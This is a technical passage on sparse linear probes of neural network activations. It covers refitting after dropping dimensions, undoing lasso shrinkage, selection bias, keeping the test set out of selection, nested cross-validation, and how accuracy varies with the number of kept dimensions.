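Suppose two dimensions form a noise-cancelling pair like the one in the previous section, with $x_1 = s + e$ and $x_2 = e$. The target $s$ and the noise $e$ are independent, and both now have variance 1. The full probe, $x_1 - x_2$, has no error.

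If we drop $x_2$ without refitting, the truncated probe predicts $x_1 = s + e$, so its error is $e$ and its mean squared error is 1. A probe that always predicts zero has an error of $s$, and its mean squared error is also 1. Truncation therefore loses all of the full probe's improvement in mean squared error over always predicting zero.

To refit, we need the variance of $x_1$, which is 2, and its covariance with $x_2$, which is 1. The formula gives

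$$b_1 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times (-1) = 0.5$$

The prediction is now $0.5s + 0.5e$, the error is $0.5e - 0.5s$, and the mean squared error is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Half the variance of $x_1$ is noise that the probe can no longer subtract, so it can reduce the error only by making smaller predictions.

Dropping $x_1$ instead is a worse choice, but refitting still reduces the error. The truncated probe predicts $-e$, which has a mean squared error of 2, twice that of predicting zero. The refitted weight on $x_2$ is $-1 + 1 = 0$, which is correct because $x_2$ alone carries no information about $s$.

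If a removed dimension has a non-zero mean, deleting it shifts the probe's average score by the dimension's weight times that mean. Correcting this shift requires a new offset $b$ or centring the data first. Most probes are logistic, and logistic regression has no such closed formula. Refitting a logistic probe still transfers weight between correlated dimensions, but it generally changes the kept weights even when the removed dimensions are uncorrelated with them. A logistic probe that loses a useful dimension has less information, so refitting shrinks its remaining weights and makes its probabilities less extreme. Without refitting, the truncated probe tends to be overconfident.

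### When refitting changes the AUC

In the example, refitting halves the error but doesn't change the AUC, because $x_1$ and $0.5x_1$ rank the examples in the same order. With one kept dimension, multiplying the weight by any positive number affects only the threshold for predicting "yes" and the calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies). A researcher who reports AUC for a 1-sparse probe can usually skip the refit.

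The exception is a change of sign. Let $x_1 = s + e$ as before, but let $x_2 = e + 0.5s$. The full probe is $2x_1 - 2x_2$, which again equals $s$. If we keep only $x_2$, its truncated weight is $-2$, but its refitted weight is $+0.4$, because $x_2$ on its own rises with $s$. If $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $e$ is Gaussian, the refitted probe has an AUC of 0.76, while the truncated probe's is 0.24, which is below chance.

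With two or more kept dimensions, refitting can change the ratio between the weights, and no rescaling can imitate that. Suppose the target is $t + u$, the sum of two independent signals with variance 1, and the network has three dimensions:

$$x_1 = t + e, \qquad x_2 = e, \qquad x_3 = u$$

The full probe is $x_1 - x_2 + x_3$. Dropping $x_2$ leaves the truncated probe $x_1 + x_3$, which has a mean squared error of 1. The refitted probe is $0.5x_1 + x_3$, which gives the noisy dimension $x_1$ half the weight of the clean dimension $x_3$ and has an error of 0.5. Rescaling the truncated probe by the best constant would reduce its error only to 0.67, because the two dimensions would still have equal weight. The truncated and refitted probes also rank examples differently, so their AUCs can differ.

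### Undoing the shrinkage of an L1 penalty

So far the full probe has had no penalty. An L1 penalty gives refitting something else to correct, because it makes the surviving weights too small. If the probe minimises half the mean squared error plus $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, then the equation for the non-zero weights gains a term $\lambda g_S$, where $g_S$ lists their signs as $+1$ or $-1$. Refitting without the penalty then gives

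$$b_S = w_S + \Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\left(\Sigma_{SR}\, w_R + \lambda g_S\right)$$

If we keep every dimension that has a non-zero weight, $w_R$ is zero and the refit only has to correct the shrinkage. For example, suppose three uncorrelated dimensions with variance 1 have unpenalised weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from each weight, stopping at zero, which leaves 0.7, 0.2 and 0. Refitting on the two kept dimensions restores their weights to 1.0 and 0.5. This corrects the ratio between the weights as well as their scale, since the penalty had raised the ratio from 2 to 3.5.

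Statisticians had already studied this problem in the lasso, which is least squares with an L1 penalty. A single $\lambda$ controls both which variables are excluded and how much the remaining weights shrink. A $\lambda$ large enough to exclude the useless variables shrinks the useful weights too much. Choosing $\lambda$ by prediction error therefore favours a smaller value, and Meinshausen (2007) points out that the lasso then lets in many noise variables.

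His remedy, the relaxed lasso, runs the lasso once to select the variables and then again on only those variables. Meinshausen writes in the notes to his software that the second run may use a different penalty. This penalty determines how much of the lasso's shrinkage the refit removes. In the example above, a second penalty of 0.3 would return the lasso's own weights of 0.7 and 0.2, a penalty of 0.15 would give 0.85 and 0.35, and no penalty would give the full refit.

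Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, analysed the full refit, which they call OLS post-Lasso. They proved that, under common conditions, its error shrinks at least as fast as the lasso's as the sample grows, and that it has less bias. This holds even when the lasso misses some of the relevant variables, because the ones it misses have small coefficients. With $n$ examples, $p$ variables and $s$ relevant ones, the lasso's error is of order $\sqrt{s \log p / n}$. If the lasso selects exactly the relevant variables, refitting removes the $\log p$ factor, which comes from not knowing in advance which variables are relevant. Perfect selection is rare because it requires large, well-separated coefficients and nearly uncorrelated variables.

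They also studied deleting the smallest lasso weights before refitting, which is closer to keeping the top $k$. Deleting too many can ruin the fit if the signal consists of many small weights, so they delete as many as possible while the refitted model still fits the sample at least as well as the lasso did. This rule did well in their simulations and would be easy to apply to probes.

A full refit is not always best. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, compared the lasso with methods that choose a subset and fit it without shrinkage. The lasso generally predicted better when the signal was weak relative to the noise, and best subset selection when it was strong. With a weak signal the estimated weights are mostly noise, so shrinking them helps. The overall winner was a simplified relaxed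 lasso, which blends the two sets of weights:

$$\gamma\, w^{\text{lasso}} + (1 - \gamma)\, w^{\text{refit}}$$

Choosing $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 on validation data lets the blend do about as well as the better method in each case. Huang (2021) got similar accuracy by refitting with boosting, which builds up the weights in small steps, and in some settings kept fewer variables.

Probes often have a stronger signal than the data Hastie and colleagues had in mind. They consider it typical for a model of noisy observational data to explain 20% of the variance. A probe that is right 95% of the time on two equally common classes explains about 81% of the variance in the labels, which favours a full refit. The comparison is rough because their simulations use continuous targets. The signal would also be weak for a feature that the network barely represents.

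If the kept dimensions separate the training classes perfectly, an unpenalised logistic refit has no finite solution, because scaling up the separating weights always improves the fit. Hastie, Narasimhan and Tibshirani warn in *The Relaxed Lasso*, a guide to refitting in the glmnet software, that logistic refits may fail to converge. Their optional fix approaches the unpenalised fit through a series of decreasing penalties. For a probe, keeping a small L2 penalty in the refit is simpler.

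### Refitting on the training data

The probe can be refit on the training set, just as the theory above uses the same data for selection and refitting. The training set is usually the largest, and its activations have already been computed. The drawback is that it was also used to choose the dimensions, some of which may have been kept by chance.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated dimensions, none of them related to the label, and the dimensions and the label all have variance 1. With 400 training examples, each estimated weight is random, with mean zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. The largest of the 1,000 will be about 0.17 in absolute value. If we keep that dimension and refit on the same 400 examples, we get 0.17 again, because the data still contains the chance correlation that made its weight the largest. If we refit on new examples instead, the weight would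 be zero on average.

Selection can also inflate the weights of useful dimensions, but only those near the cut-off. A dimension with a true weight of 0.6 will be selected regardless of the noise, so its estimate is as likely to be too small as too large. A dimension with a true weight of 0.15 may be selected only when noise raises its estimate, so its weight is too large on average when it is selected.

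An L1 penalty partly hides this effect because it shrinks the weights that selection inflates. Hastie and colleagues measure this balance by effective degrees of freedom, which capture how closely a fit follows the noise in its training labels. Least squares on $k$ variables fixed in advance has $k$ degrees of freedom. The lasso's degrees of freedom equal the average number of variables it selects, as if those variables had been fixed in advance. Best subset selection of $k$ variables, which searches without shrinking, can have far more than $k$. The relaxed lasso usually lies between the two, so undoing the shrinkage on the training data brings back some of the extra degrees of freedom from the search.

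One can also correct the weights mathematically instead of finding new data. Panigrahi and Taylor (2019), in *Approximate selective inference via maximum likelihood*, illustrate this with the file-drawer problem, in which researchers publish only the results that pass a threshold. Let an estimate $Y$ have true mean $\beta$ and variance 1. The researcher adds random noise $W$, also with variance 1, and pursues the result only if $Y + W > 0$. When $\beta = 0$, the estimates that pass average 0.56. Their method calculates how likely each $Y$ was to pass and finds the $\beta$ that makes the observed value most likely, given that it passed. If the observed value is 0.56, the corrected estimate is 0. The added noise makes the selection depend less on $Y$, which leaves more information for the estimate. They extend the method to the lasso, but it relies on a Gaussian model and requires adding noise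 to the selection step. More text is often easy to get for a probe, so refitting on separate examples is simpler.

### Refitting on validation data

Refitting the probe on validation data avoids the chance correlations in the training set, provided that the validation data was not also used to choose the dimensions. The greedy searches of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues and of Stańczak and colleagues do not meet this condition, because they pick dimensions by their performance on validation data. Refitting on that same data would be no more independent of the selection than ranking dimensions by a probe's weights and then refitting on that probe's training set.

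In *High-dimensional variable selection*, Wasserman and Roeder (2007) use three sets of data to satisfy the condition. They use the first to find a candidate set of variables for each value of a tuning parameter, such as the lasso's $\lambda$, and the second to pick the value with the lowest prediction error. On the third, they refit the chosen variables by least squares and discard those whose weights are small relative to their standard errors. They call the first two stages screening and the last one cleaning. In a study of bone density in 860 men, they artificially strengthened the weak effects of three genetic variants to see whether the method would find them. Screening cut 2,066 candidate terms to ten, and cleaning left only those three variants.

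Wasserman and Roeder also analysed a version without the third set, in which the second set both picks $\lambda$ and refits the weights. To keep the same guarantee against false discoveries, this version needs a much higher cut-off, which they call "hopelessly large", for the ratio of a weight to its standard error. With 100 examples, 1,000 variables, at most ten kept and a 5% error rate, their formula gives a cut-off of about 377, compared with 2.8 for three sets.

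Using the same validation set to choose $k$ and refit compromises its independence only slightly, because choosing $k$ involves far less freedom than the bound allows for. If the training set has already fixed the ranking, trying $k$ from 1 to 10 means considering ten sets, which contain 55 weights in total. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, raises the cut-off only from 2.8 to 3.3 for 55 tests. Choosing among thousands of individual dimensions on the validation set would compromise its independence much more.

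Splitting the data three ways can cause the method to miss more of the relevant variables. In simulations with 100 observations and 1,000 variables, Wasserman and Roeder's lasso version found 17% of the relevant variables on average. When they used two halves and chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the first, it found 57%, and the chance of any false discovery stayed just under the 5% target. Cross-validation fits on part of a dataset, scores on the rest, and rotates the parts. *Beyond Support in Two-Stage Variable Selection* (2015) adopts the same split into halves and reports important gains in sensitivity. A researcher building a probe can likewise choose $k$ by cross-validation on the training set, which leaves the validation set untouched for the refit.

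However, refitting on independent data does not fix a bad selection. One of Wasserman and Roeder's simulations had two relevant variables whose effects nearly cancelled, and two irrelevant variables that were almost copies of them. With the data split in half, the lasso version made a false discovery 38% of the time with 100 observations and 48% with 1,000. If screening drops a relevant variable, the term $\Sigma_{SR}\, w_R$ shifts its weight onto the correlated variables that remain, and a larger refitting set only estimates that shifted weight more precisely. Activations contain many near-copies, so a refitted weight can be accurate for prediction and still be on the wrong dimension.

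The results of a single random split can also depend strongly on which examples fall in which part, as *P-values for high-dimensional regression* (2008) shows. Repeating the selection and refit with several splits would show whether the kept dimensions and their weights are stable.

### Pooling both sets

After fixing the dimensions, $k$ and the penalty, the researcher can also refit on the training and validation sets together. This uses the most examples but keeps some of the bias, since the training examples still contain the noise that influenced the selection.

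We can compare the three options using the earlier example. Suppose there are 400 training examples and 100 validation examples, and the part of the label that the probe can't explain has variance 1. The table shows the average squared error of one refitted weight, both for a dimension strong enough to be selected every time and for a useless dimension that ranked first out of 1,000 by chance.

| Data for the refit | Strong dimension | Lucky useless dimension |
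|---|---|---|
| Training (400) | 0.0025 | 0.029 |
| Validation (100) | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| Both (500) | 0.0020 | 0.019 |

The strong dimension has no selection bias to avoid, and its error is four times as large with the small validation set as with the training set. For the useless dimension, the validation set is clearly best. The errors add up when the dimensions are uncorrelated, so a probe with five strong dimensions and one useless dimension selected by chance has a total error of about 0.042 with training data, 0.060 with validation data and 0.029 with both. Pooling the data gives the lowest error here because most of the kept dimensions are useful. If most had been selected by chance, the validation set alone would give the lowest error.

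Refitting the weights of $k$ kept dimensions on $m$ independent examples adds roughly $k/m$ times the noise variance to the prediction error, as long as $k$ is much smaller than $m$. Ten weights and 1,000 examples add about 1% of the noise variance. With fifty weights and 100 examples, the approximation no longer applies and the error roughly doubles, so using independent data is hardly worthwhile. Rare features increase the error further, because if a feature occurs 1% of the time, 1,000 validation examples include only about ten positives.

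Pooling the training and validation data is the sensible default for a probe used for prediction, and a separate test set will measure any remaining bias. The case for refitting on untouched validation data is stronger when the weights themselves are the finding, for example when a researcher claims that a neuron's activation is evidence against a feature, or that one neuron matters twice as much as another. An inflated weight would then be a false result. Most sparse probes also have few enough weights to estimate from a moderate number of new examples.

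## Why the test set must play no part in selection

Refitting on fresh data removes selection bias from a probe's weights, but the probe's reported score can still have the same bias if the researcher used the test set to help choose the dimensions. The probe can then look accurate on a feature that the network doesn't represent at all.

### The argument

Selecting dimensions is a form of fitting, because a $k$-sparse probe has $d$ weights and selection decides which $d - k$ of them are zero. A researcher who ranks dimensions by how well they separate the test examples has used the test labels to set weights, even if the non-zero values are fitted on other data.

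The second premise is that a score on data used for fitting overstates performance on new data. Suppose that several candidate probes exist before the test data arrives. Candidate $i$ has true accuracy $a_i$ and scores $a_i + e_i$ on the test set, where $e_i$ is sampling error with mean zero. The researcher reports the highest score, which belongs to candidate $w$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[a_w + e_w] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i (a_i + e_i)\big] \;\ge\; \max_i a_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[a_w]$$

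The first inequality holds because the highest score is never below the score of the truly best candidate, which on average equals that candidate's true accuracy. The second holds because the winner's true accuracy can't exceed the best candidate's. So the reported score is, on average, at least as high as the winner's true accuracy, and strictly higher whenever luck can change which candidate wins.

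A researcher has to fix the dimensions, $k$, the layer and the penalty before scoring the test set. Otherwise, the test score can overstate how well the probe performs on new data. The size of the overstatement depends on how many candidates there are, how much their scores vary independently, and how many test examples there are.

### A probe built from noise

Suppose a test set has 100 examples, 50 positive and 50 negative, with labels assigned at random. Each activation vector has 4,096 independent dimensions of Gaussian noise, each with variance 1. No probe can do better than 50% on new examples.

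On the test set, the difference between the two class means of one dimension has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/50 + 1/50} = 0.2$. The largest of 4,096 such differences, ignoring sign, is on average about 3.78 standard deviations, or 0.756. If the researcher picks that dimension and puts the threshold halfway between the class means, each mean lies 0.378 from the threshold on its correct side. The values scatter around their means with a standard deviation of about 1, so the apparent accuracy is

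$$\Phi(0.378) \approx 0.65$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Now let the researcher keep the best 20 dimensions and add them up, flipping the sign of any dimension that is lower for the positive test examples. Their differences average about 3.11 standard deviations, or 0.622, so each dimension moves the class means 0.311 from the threshold. The sum moves them $20 \times 0.311 = 6.22$, while its noise has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{20} = 4.47$. The apparent accuracy is

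$$\Phi(6.22 / 4.47) = \Phi(1.39) \approx 0.92$$

This probe has 20 equal weights and no fitted values except signs and a threshold. It looks excellent and is a coin toss.

Adding more candidate dimensions has less effect than keeping more of them. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) approximates the largest of $K$ independent noise scores, again ignoring sign, as $\sqrt{2 \ln 2K}$. For 4,096 dimensions this gives 4.25, somewhat above the 3.78 used here because the formula leaves out smaller terms, but it correctly shows that the largest score grows slowly with $K$. Ten times as many dimensions would raise the 3.78 only to 4.32, and the best dimension's apparent accuracy from 65% to 67%.

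### Which step used the test labels

In this example, both the ranking and the signs came from the test set. Suppose instead that only the ranking, by absolute difference, comes from the test set, and the signs come from an independent training set. In pure noise, the training signs are unrelated to the test signs, so about half of the 20 dimensions have the wrong sign for the test set. On average, their contributions cancel those of the other half, and the expected score is 50%.

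Selecting dimensions on the test set makes the score more erratic. The ranking picks the dimensions with the largest chance differences, so the score can land far from 50% in either direction, depending on how the signs fall. Its standard deviation is about 12 percentage points, compared with 5 for a test set of the same size that played no part in selection. A score of 65% is then unremarkable, but a researcher who assumed a standard deviation of 5 points would mistake it for a clear discovery.

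Selecting dimensions on the test set also inflates the average accuracy when the activations carry some signal. Suppose the true class means differ by 0.1 in every dimension, so that a single dimension is right 52% of the time, and the training set has 10,000 examples, enough to get nearly every sign right. Any 20 of these dimensions together then have a true accuracy of about 59%. If the researcher ranks the dimensions on the 100 test examples, the top 20 appear to be 92% accurate. Most of them rank highly because a chance difference between the classes in the test set added to the true difference. The signs learned from the training set match the true difference, so they match the chance difference too.

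Ranking dimensions by absolute difference on test data does not inflate the test score on average when there is no signal, but it inflates the score almost as much as a full leak when every dimension carries a weak signal. Nobody knows beforehand which case applies, so the test set must play no part in selection.

### Leaks in gene studies and benchmark datasets

Geneticists met this problem early because their data, like a probing dataset, has few samples and thousands of measurements on each. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) examined rules for diagnosing cancer from the activity of a few genes. It described the mistake of choosing the genes on all the tissue samples and only then cross-validating the classifier. Each held-out sample has already helped to choose the genes, so it isn't really held out. According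 to the summary in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006), this mistake produces error estimates close to zero even when there is no real difference between the classes.

With 40 samples and 6,000 genes that are pure noise, choosing the ten best genes on all 40 samples and then cross-validating an equal-weight sum of them would give an estimated error of about 4%, although the true error is 50%.

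Varma and Simon studied a smaller leak, caused by tuning only one or two of a classifier's settings. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of the same size, with 20 samples per class, 6,000 features and no difference between the classes. One classifier was a support vector machine that used three features, which they correctly chose again inside every fold. The other was shrunken centroids, which assigns a sample to the nearest class average after pulling the averages towards each other. They tuned each classifier's settings to minimise the cross-validated error, then treated that minimum as an estimate of the true error. This estimate averaged 41.7% for the support vector machine and 37.8% for shrunken centroids, but the true error was 50% for both. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 points too low.

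The broadest evidence on how often such leaks matter in ordinary data comes from Roth's single-author preprint *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026). Roth ran a correct workflow and a leaky one on each of 2,047 tabular classification datasets, using the same five-fold splits, and compared their AUCs. Picking the best of ten model configurations by test score, instead of picking one at random as the correct workflow did, raised AUC by 0.040 on average and in 92% of datasets. Rescaling the data with statistics from all rows, a mistake that textbooks warn about, had almost no effect on AUC.

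Part of the 0.040 gain is real, because the best of ten configurations is often better than a random one. Roth estimates that chance explains about 90% of the gain at 2,000 rows and only 10% at 10,000. With one configuration there is nothing to choose between, so the two workflows should score the same on average, yet the leaky score was 0.021 lower. Roth attributes this to noise, but noise should average out over so many datasets, so the two scores probably differ in some other way as well.

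Roth's closest result to sparse probing concerns selecting features before splitting the data. This added only 0.001 to AUC across 72 datasets with ordinary proportions of features to rows. Across 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten rows, it added 0.018 on average, and up to 0.10 where there were about as many features as rows. Probing data is at the high end of this range. For example, a layer with 16,384 neurons and 5,000 labelled examples has more than three features per row. Roth tested only tabular datasets, and the preprint leaves open whether the figures carry over to other kinds of data, but the larger effect at higher feature-to-row ratios is a concern for sparse probing.

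### Is a large test set protection enough?

A larger test set reduces the leak, because chance differences between class means shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. The table repeats the noise example for three test set sizes, with signs matched to the test labels.

| Test examples | Best dimension | Best 20 | Best 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 92% | nearly 100% |
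| 1,000 | 55% | 67% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 56% | 63% |

With 10,000 examples, selecting on the test set inflates a 1-sparse probe's score by under two points, which many researchers could accept. It still inflates the score of a 200-dimension probe by 13 points, even when there is no real signal. The number of examples can also be misleading, since 10,000 tokens from 100 documents may contain little more independent information than 100 examples.

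### What if the test set only chose k?

Using the test set only to choose among subsets of dimensions leaks much less information than using it to rank the dimensions. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, a study of gene selection, similarly calls the bias most severe when researchers identify genes from the whole dataset, and less severe when they build a series of gene subsets on training samples and use validation samples only to pick the best subset.

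Suppose a researcher compares ten values of $k$ on 100 test examples, and the true accuracy of all ten probes is at chance. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the scores were independent, the best would be too high by about 1.54 standard errors on average, or 7.7 points. But the top five dimensions include the top four, so the probes make many of the same mistakes. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, the average error in the best score falls to 2.4 points. With that correlation and 1,000 test examples, it is 0.8 points. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on predicting the properties of chemicals, also says that selection bias may be absent or negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models.

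The objection is partly right, but two points still matter when the claim is that a sparse probe comes within two points of the full one. The search is also often large. Ten values of $k$, 32 layers and six penalties make 1,920 candidates, and probes on different layers agree less than probes on overlapping dimensions. Choosing $k$ on a validation set works just as well and takes very little extra work.

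Kantamneni and colleagues warn against picking the best of many SAEs by test AUC, and they choose among probing methods by validation AUC. But in a preliminary step they used average test AUC to narrow down their SAEs, settling on those that allow more latents to be active at once, which is a mild leak. The average covered 113 datasets with nearly 2,000 test examples each, so there was little noise to exploit. Any leak would also have favoured SAE probes, so it does not undermine their conclusion that SAE probes do not help.

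### The benchmark evidence

For years, thousands of researchers compared image classifiers on the same few test sets, and the damage from this reuse seems to have been slight. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

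Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder and that the old scores weren't inflated by much, although the drop looks like the effect of overused test sets and Roth cites it as such. They split the drop into an adaptivity gap, which comes from tuning models to the old test set, a distribution gap, which comes from differences in the new images, and ordinary sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error could account for about one point. They couldn't separate the other two gaps using a single model, so they compared many models from different years. If tuning had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more, because their designers had had more time to tune to the old images. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly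 changed. They could also recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) had already found that tuning on test error did not cause overfitting on CIFAR-10.

This is good evidence, but it concerns a different kind of choice. The image classifiers learned their weights from separate training data, and people used the test labels only to choose between finished models. With 10,000 test images, picking the best of 1,000 independent and equally good models at 95% accuracy would inflate the score by only about 0.7 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests the inflation would be even smaller, because models that agree on most images give people less to choose between. It also cites evidence that having many classes protects a benchmark from overuse, but a yes-or-no probe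 has only two.

Ranking 4,096 dimensions on a few hundred test examples has none of these protections. The benchmark results are somewhat reassuring about comparing a few finished probes on one test set, but they don't justify using test labels to build a probe.

### The validation score becomes optimistic too

All of this applies to any data that has guided a choice, including the validation set. Varma and Simon consider $K$ equally good settings whose estimated errors are independent and each as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that at least one estimate is too low is $1 - (1/2)^K$, which is 99.9% for ten settings. The researcher reports the lowest estimate, so this is also the chance that the reported error is too low.

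Refitting the probe on the validation set inflates the validation score further, because it becomes a training score. If a researcher refits a probe on ten pure-noise dimensions using 100 validation examples, the probe will classify about 62% of those examples correctly. With 1,000 examples, the figure is about 54%.

Validation data is meant to be used in these ways. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first separating model selection from model assessment, as "cross-validatory choice" and "cross-validatory assessment". A validation score is fine for choosing $k$ but should not be reported as the probe's accuracy.

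### Schedules that keep the test set clean

With plenty of labelled examples, the recipe's three-way split is enough. Out of 5,000 examples, a researcher might put 3,000 in the training set and 1,000 each in the validation and test sets. The researcher records the chosen layer, penalty, $k$ and dimensions, refits on the 4,000 training and validation examples together, and only then scores the test set. If the true accuracy is 90%, the test score has a 95% interval of about 2 points either way. The researcher may also rerun the ranking on those 4,000 examples before the refit. The test score remains unbiased, though $k$ was chosen using a slightly different list of dimensions.

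If a researcher changes the layer because of a disappointing test score, the test set has become a validation set, and the next version of the probe needs a new test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* mentions methods that allow more reuse of held-out data by adding noise to the results computed from it, but for most probing work it is easier to label more text.

With only a few hundred examples, a separate test set is either too small to measure anything or too large to spare. Nested cross-validation lets every example serve as test data in turn. Suppose there are 300 examples in five outer folds of 60. For each outer fold, the researcher:

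1. Sets its 60 examples aside and divides the other 240 into five inner folds.
2. Holds out each inner fold in turn, and on the remaining 192 examples standardises the dimensions, fits the full probes, ranks the dimensions and refits the sparse ones.
3. Chooses the $k$ and the penalty with the best average score on the held-out inner folds.
4. Repeats the whole selection on all 240 examples with those settings.
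5. Scores the resulting probe on the 60 examples set aside.

The estimate is the average of the five outer scores. With six penalties and ten values of $k$, this takes 1,660 fits, which is practical for logistic regressions on 300 examples. Selection must run from scratch inside every fold. If the researcher ranks the dimensions once on all 300 examples and then cross-validates, the score will be wrong even if every later step is correct, as in the gene studies.

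Varma and Simon tested the nested method on simulated data. On datasets with ten genes that truly differed between the classes, it estimated the support vector machine's error at 35.3%, against a true 32.0%. For shrunken centroids on pure noise, it estimated 54.2%, against a true 50%. They attribute both gaps to fitting on 39 samples when the final classifier has 40. This plausibly explains the first gap, but on pure noise the true error is 50% however many samples are used. The second gap is more likely due to class imbalance, because leaving out one sample leaves 19 in its class and 20 in the other. The average of the smaller class is slightly noisier and so tends to lie farther from the left-out sample, which pushes the prediction towards the wrong class. Larger folds with balanced classes avoid this.

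A nested score describes the selection procedure rather than any single probe, since the five outer folds may select five different lists of dimensions. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes this point about cross-validation in general, and recommends building the final model on all the samples. A final probe built this way leaves no untouched data to test it on, so the nested score has to serve as the estimate of its performance. If the five lists barely overlap, the researcher should not claim that particular dimensions matter, even if the score is good.

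Error bars from cross-validation are usually too narrow because the folds share training data. The common 95% interval uses the standard deviation across folds divided by the square root of the number of folds. Roth found that this interval contained the held-out AUC only 55% of the time, compared with about 87% without the division.

### A worked case

Delisle and Tan trained sparse probes on SAE latents as one check of their method, and their protocol is a good one to follow when data is limited. They used four text-classification tasks, including film-review sentiment and news topic classification. For each task they sampled up to 2,000 training and 500 test examples per class, and removed duplicate texts, including any test text that also appeared in training.

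They fixed $k$ at 1, 20 and 100 in advance and reported all three, so they did not have to choose a best $k$. They tuned only the penalty strength, trying six values with five-fold cross-validation on the training set. In each fold, they repeated the standardisation and the selection of latents using only that fold's training part. They then refitted the chosen classifier on the full training set and tested it. For the film reviews, the test examples came from a split that the dataset's creators had named "validation", but it was still a valid test set because it played no part in the tuning.

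Repeating the selection in each fold matters because they ranked latents by mutual information with the class labels. Had they done this once on the whole training set, the labels of each held-out fold would have influenced which latents the probe could use, and the cross-validation might have favoured the wrong penalty. In that case the test score would still have been unbiased, since the test labels were untouched, but the probe would have been worse. Roth's results suggest that repeating the standardisation matters less, though doing both takes no extra effort.

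To use this protocol with full-probe weights, a researcher would skip the mutual information step and instead train a new full probe in every fold and rank the dimensions by its weights. Choosing one of the three values of $k$ would also belong inside the same five-fold loop.

### Duplicates, templates and tokens from one document

Even a perfect schedule fails if the same information appears on both sides of a split. In the simplest case, a text occurs in both the training and the test set, and the probe can classify it correctly by memorising it. Roth measured this effect by adding copies of evaluation rows to the training data, and found that it grew with the classifier's ability to memorise. When copies made up 30%, the AUC of decision trees rose by 0.064 more than that of logistic regression. A sparse probe is a logistic regression with few weights, so it should be affected less than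 most classifiers, but searching over thousands of dimensions restores some of the ability to memorise.

Removing exact duplicates leaves near-duplicates, such as reposted articles with a new headline or sentences from one template with different names filled in. A probe may then learn the template and appear to have learned the feature. Keeping all versions of a text, or all sentences from a template, in the same set avoids this. In a separate experiment on subject-verb agreement, Delisle and Tan went further and used different templates and different words in their calibration, selection, validation and test sets.

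Splitting tokens at random is the most common mistake in probing, because one document supplies hundreds of them. Suppose the feature is "this text is in French" and a researcher randomly assigns tokens to the training, validation and test sets. Nearly every document will then have tokens in all three. If the French documents happen to be about wine, a dimension that responds to wine will look like a French detector, and it will also score well on the test tokens because they come from the same documents. Splitting by document can reveal the error, as long as the test documents cover other subjects.

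It also gives a more realistic idea of the sample size. For one analysis, Delisle and Tan had 65,535 token activations from only 87 articles, so they computed confidence intervals by resampling whole articles instead of tokens. For a label that is constant within each document, such as its language, 87 is the better guide to how much evidence there is. A noise dimension that varies from one document to the next can then mislead about as much as in the 100-example row of the table above.

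## How accuracy changes with the number of dimensions

After ranking the dimensions, a researcher can refit a sparse probe for any $k$ and score it on held-out data. Plotting the score against $k$ gives a curve that starts with the best single dimension and ends with the full probe, where $k = d$. Researchers usually space the values of $k$ logarithmically (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), because the first few dimensions tend to matter far more than later ones.

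Some accuracy curves flatten after a few dimensions, and others rise slowly all the way to $d$. Some peak at a smaller $k$ and then fall, so a sparse probe is more accurate than the full one.

### Lost information and reduced overfitting

Dropping dimensions removes any information that only those dimensions carry, which lowers the best accuracy the probe could reach. It also leaves fewer weights to estimate, so the probe fits less of the noise in the training data. Adding training examples reduces overfitting but can't recover the lost information.

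A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the dimensions have independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the two class means differ by $\delta_j$ in dimension $j$. The probe weights each dimension by the difference in means that it estimates from $n$ training examples, half of them positive. Let $\Delta_k^2$ be the sum of $\delta_j^2$ over the $k$ kept dimensions. The accuracy on new examples is then approximately

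$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta_k^2}{2\sqrt{\Delta_k^2 + 4k/n}}\right)$$

The term $4k/n$ comes from noise in the $k$ estimated weights, and it grows with every added dimension, useful or not. With unlimited examples, the term goes to zero and the accuracy becomes $\Phi(\Delta_k/2)$, which never falls as $k$ grows.

The table shows the results of this formula for two features in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. The concentrated feature shifts only one dimension, by 3.3 standard deviations. The spread feature shifts every dimension by 0.08 standard deviations. The probe uses the most useful dimensions first.

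| k | Concentrated, n = 10,000 | Concentrated, n = 200 | Spread, n = 10,000 | Spread, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 52% | 51% |
| 16 | 95% | 95% | 56% | 53% |
| 256 | 95% | 91% | 73% | 62% |
| 1,024 | 95% | 83% | 89% | 74% |
| 4,096 | 94% | 71% | 99% | 90% |

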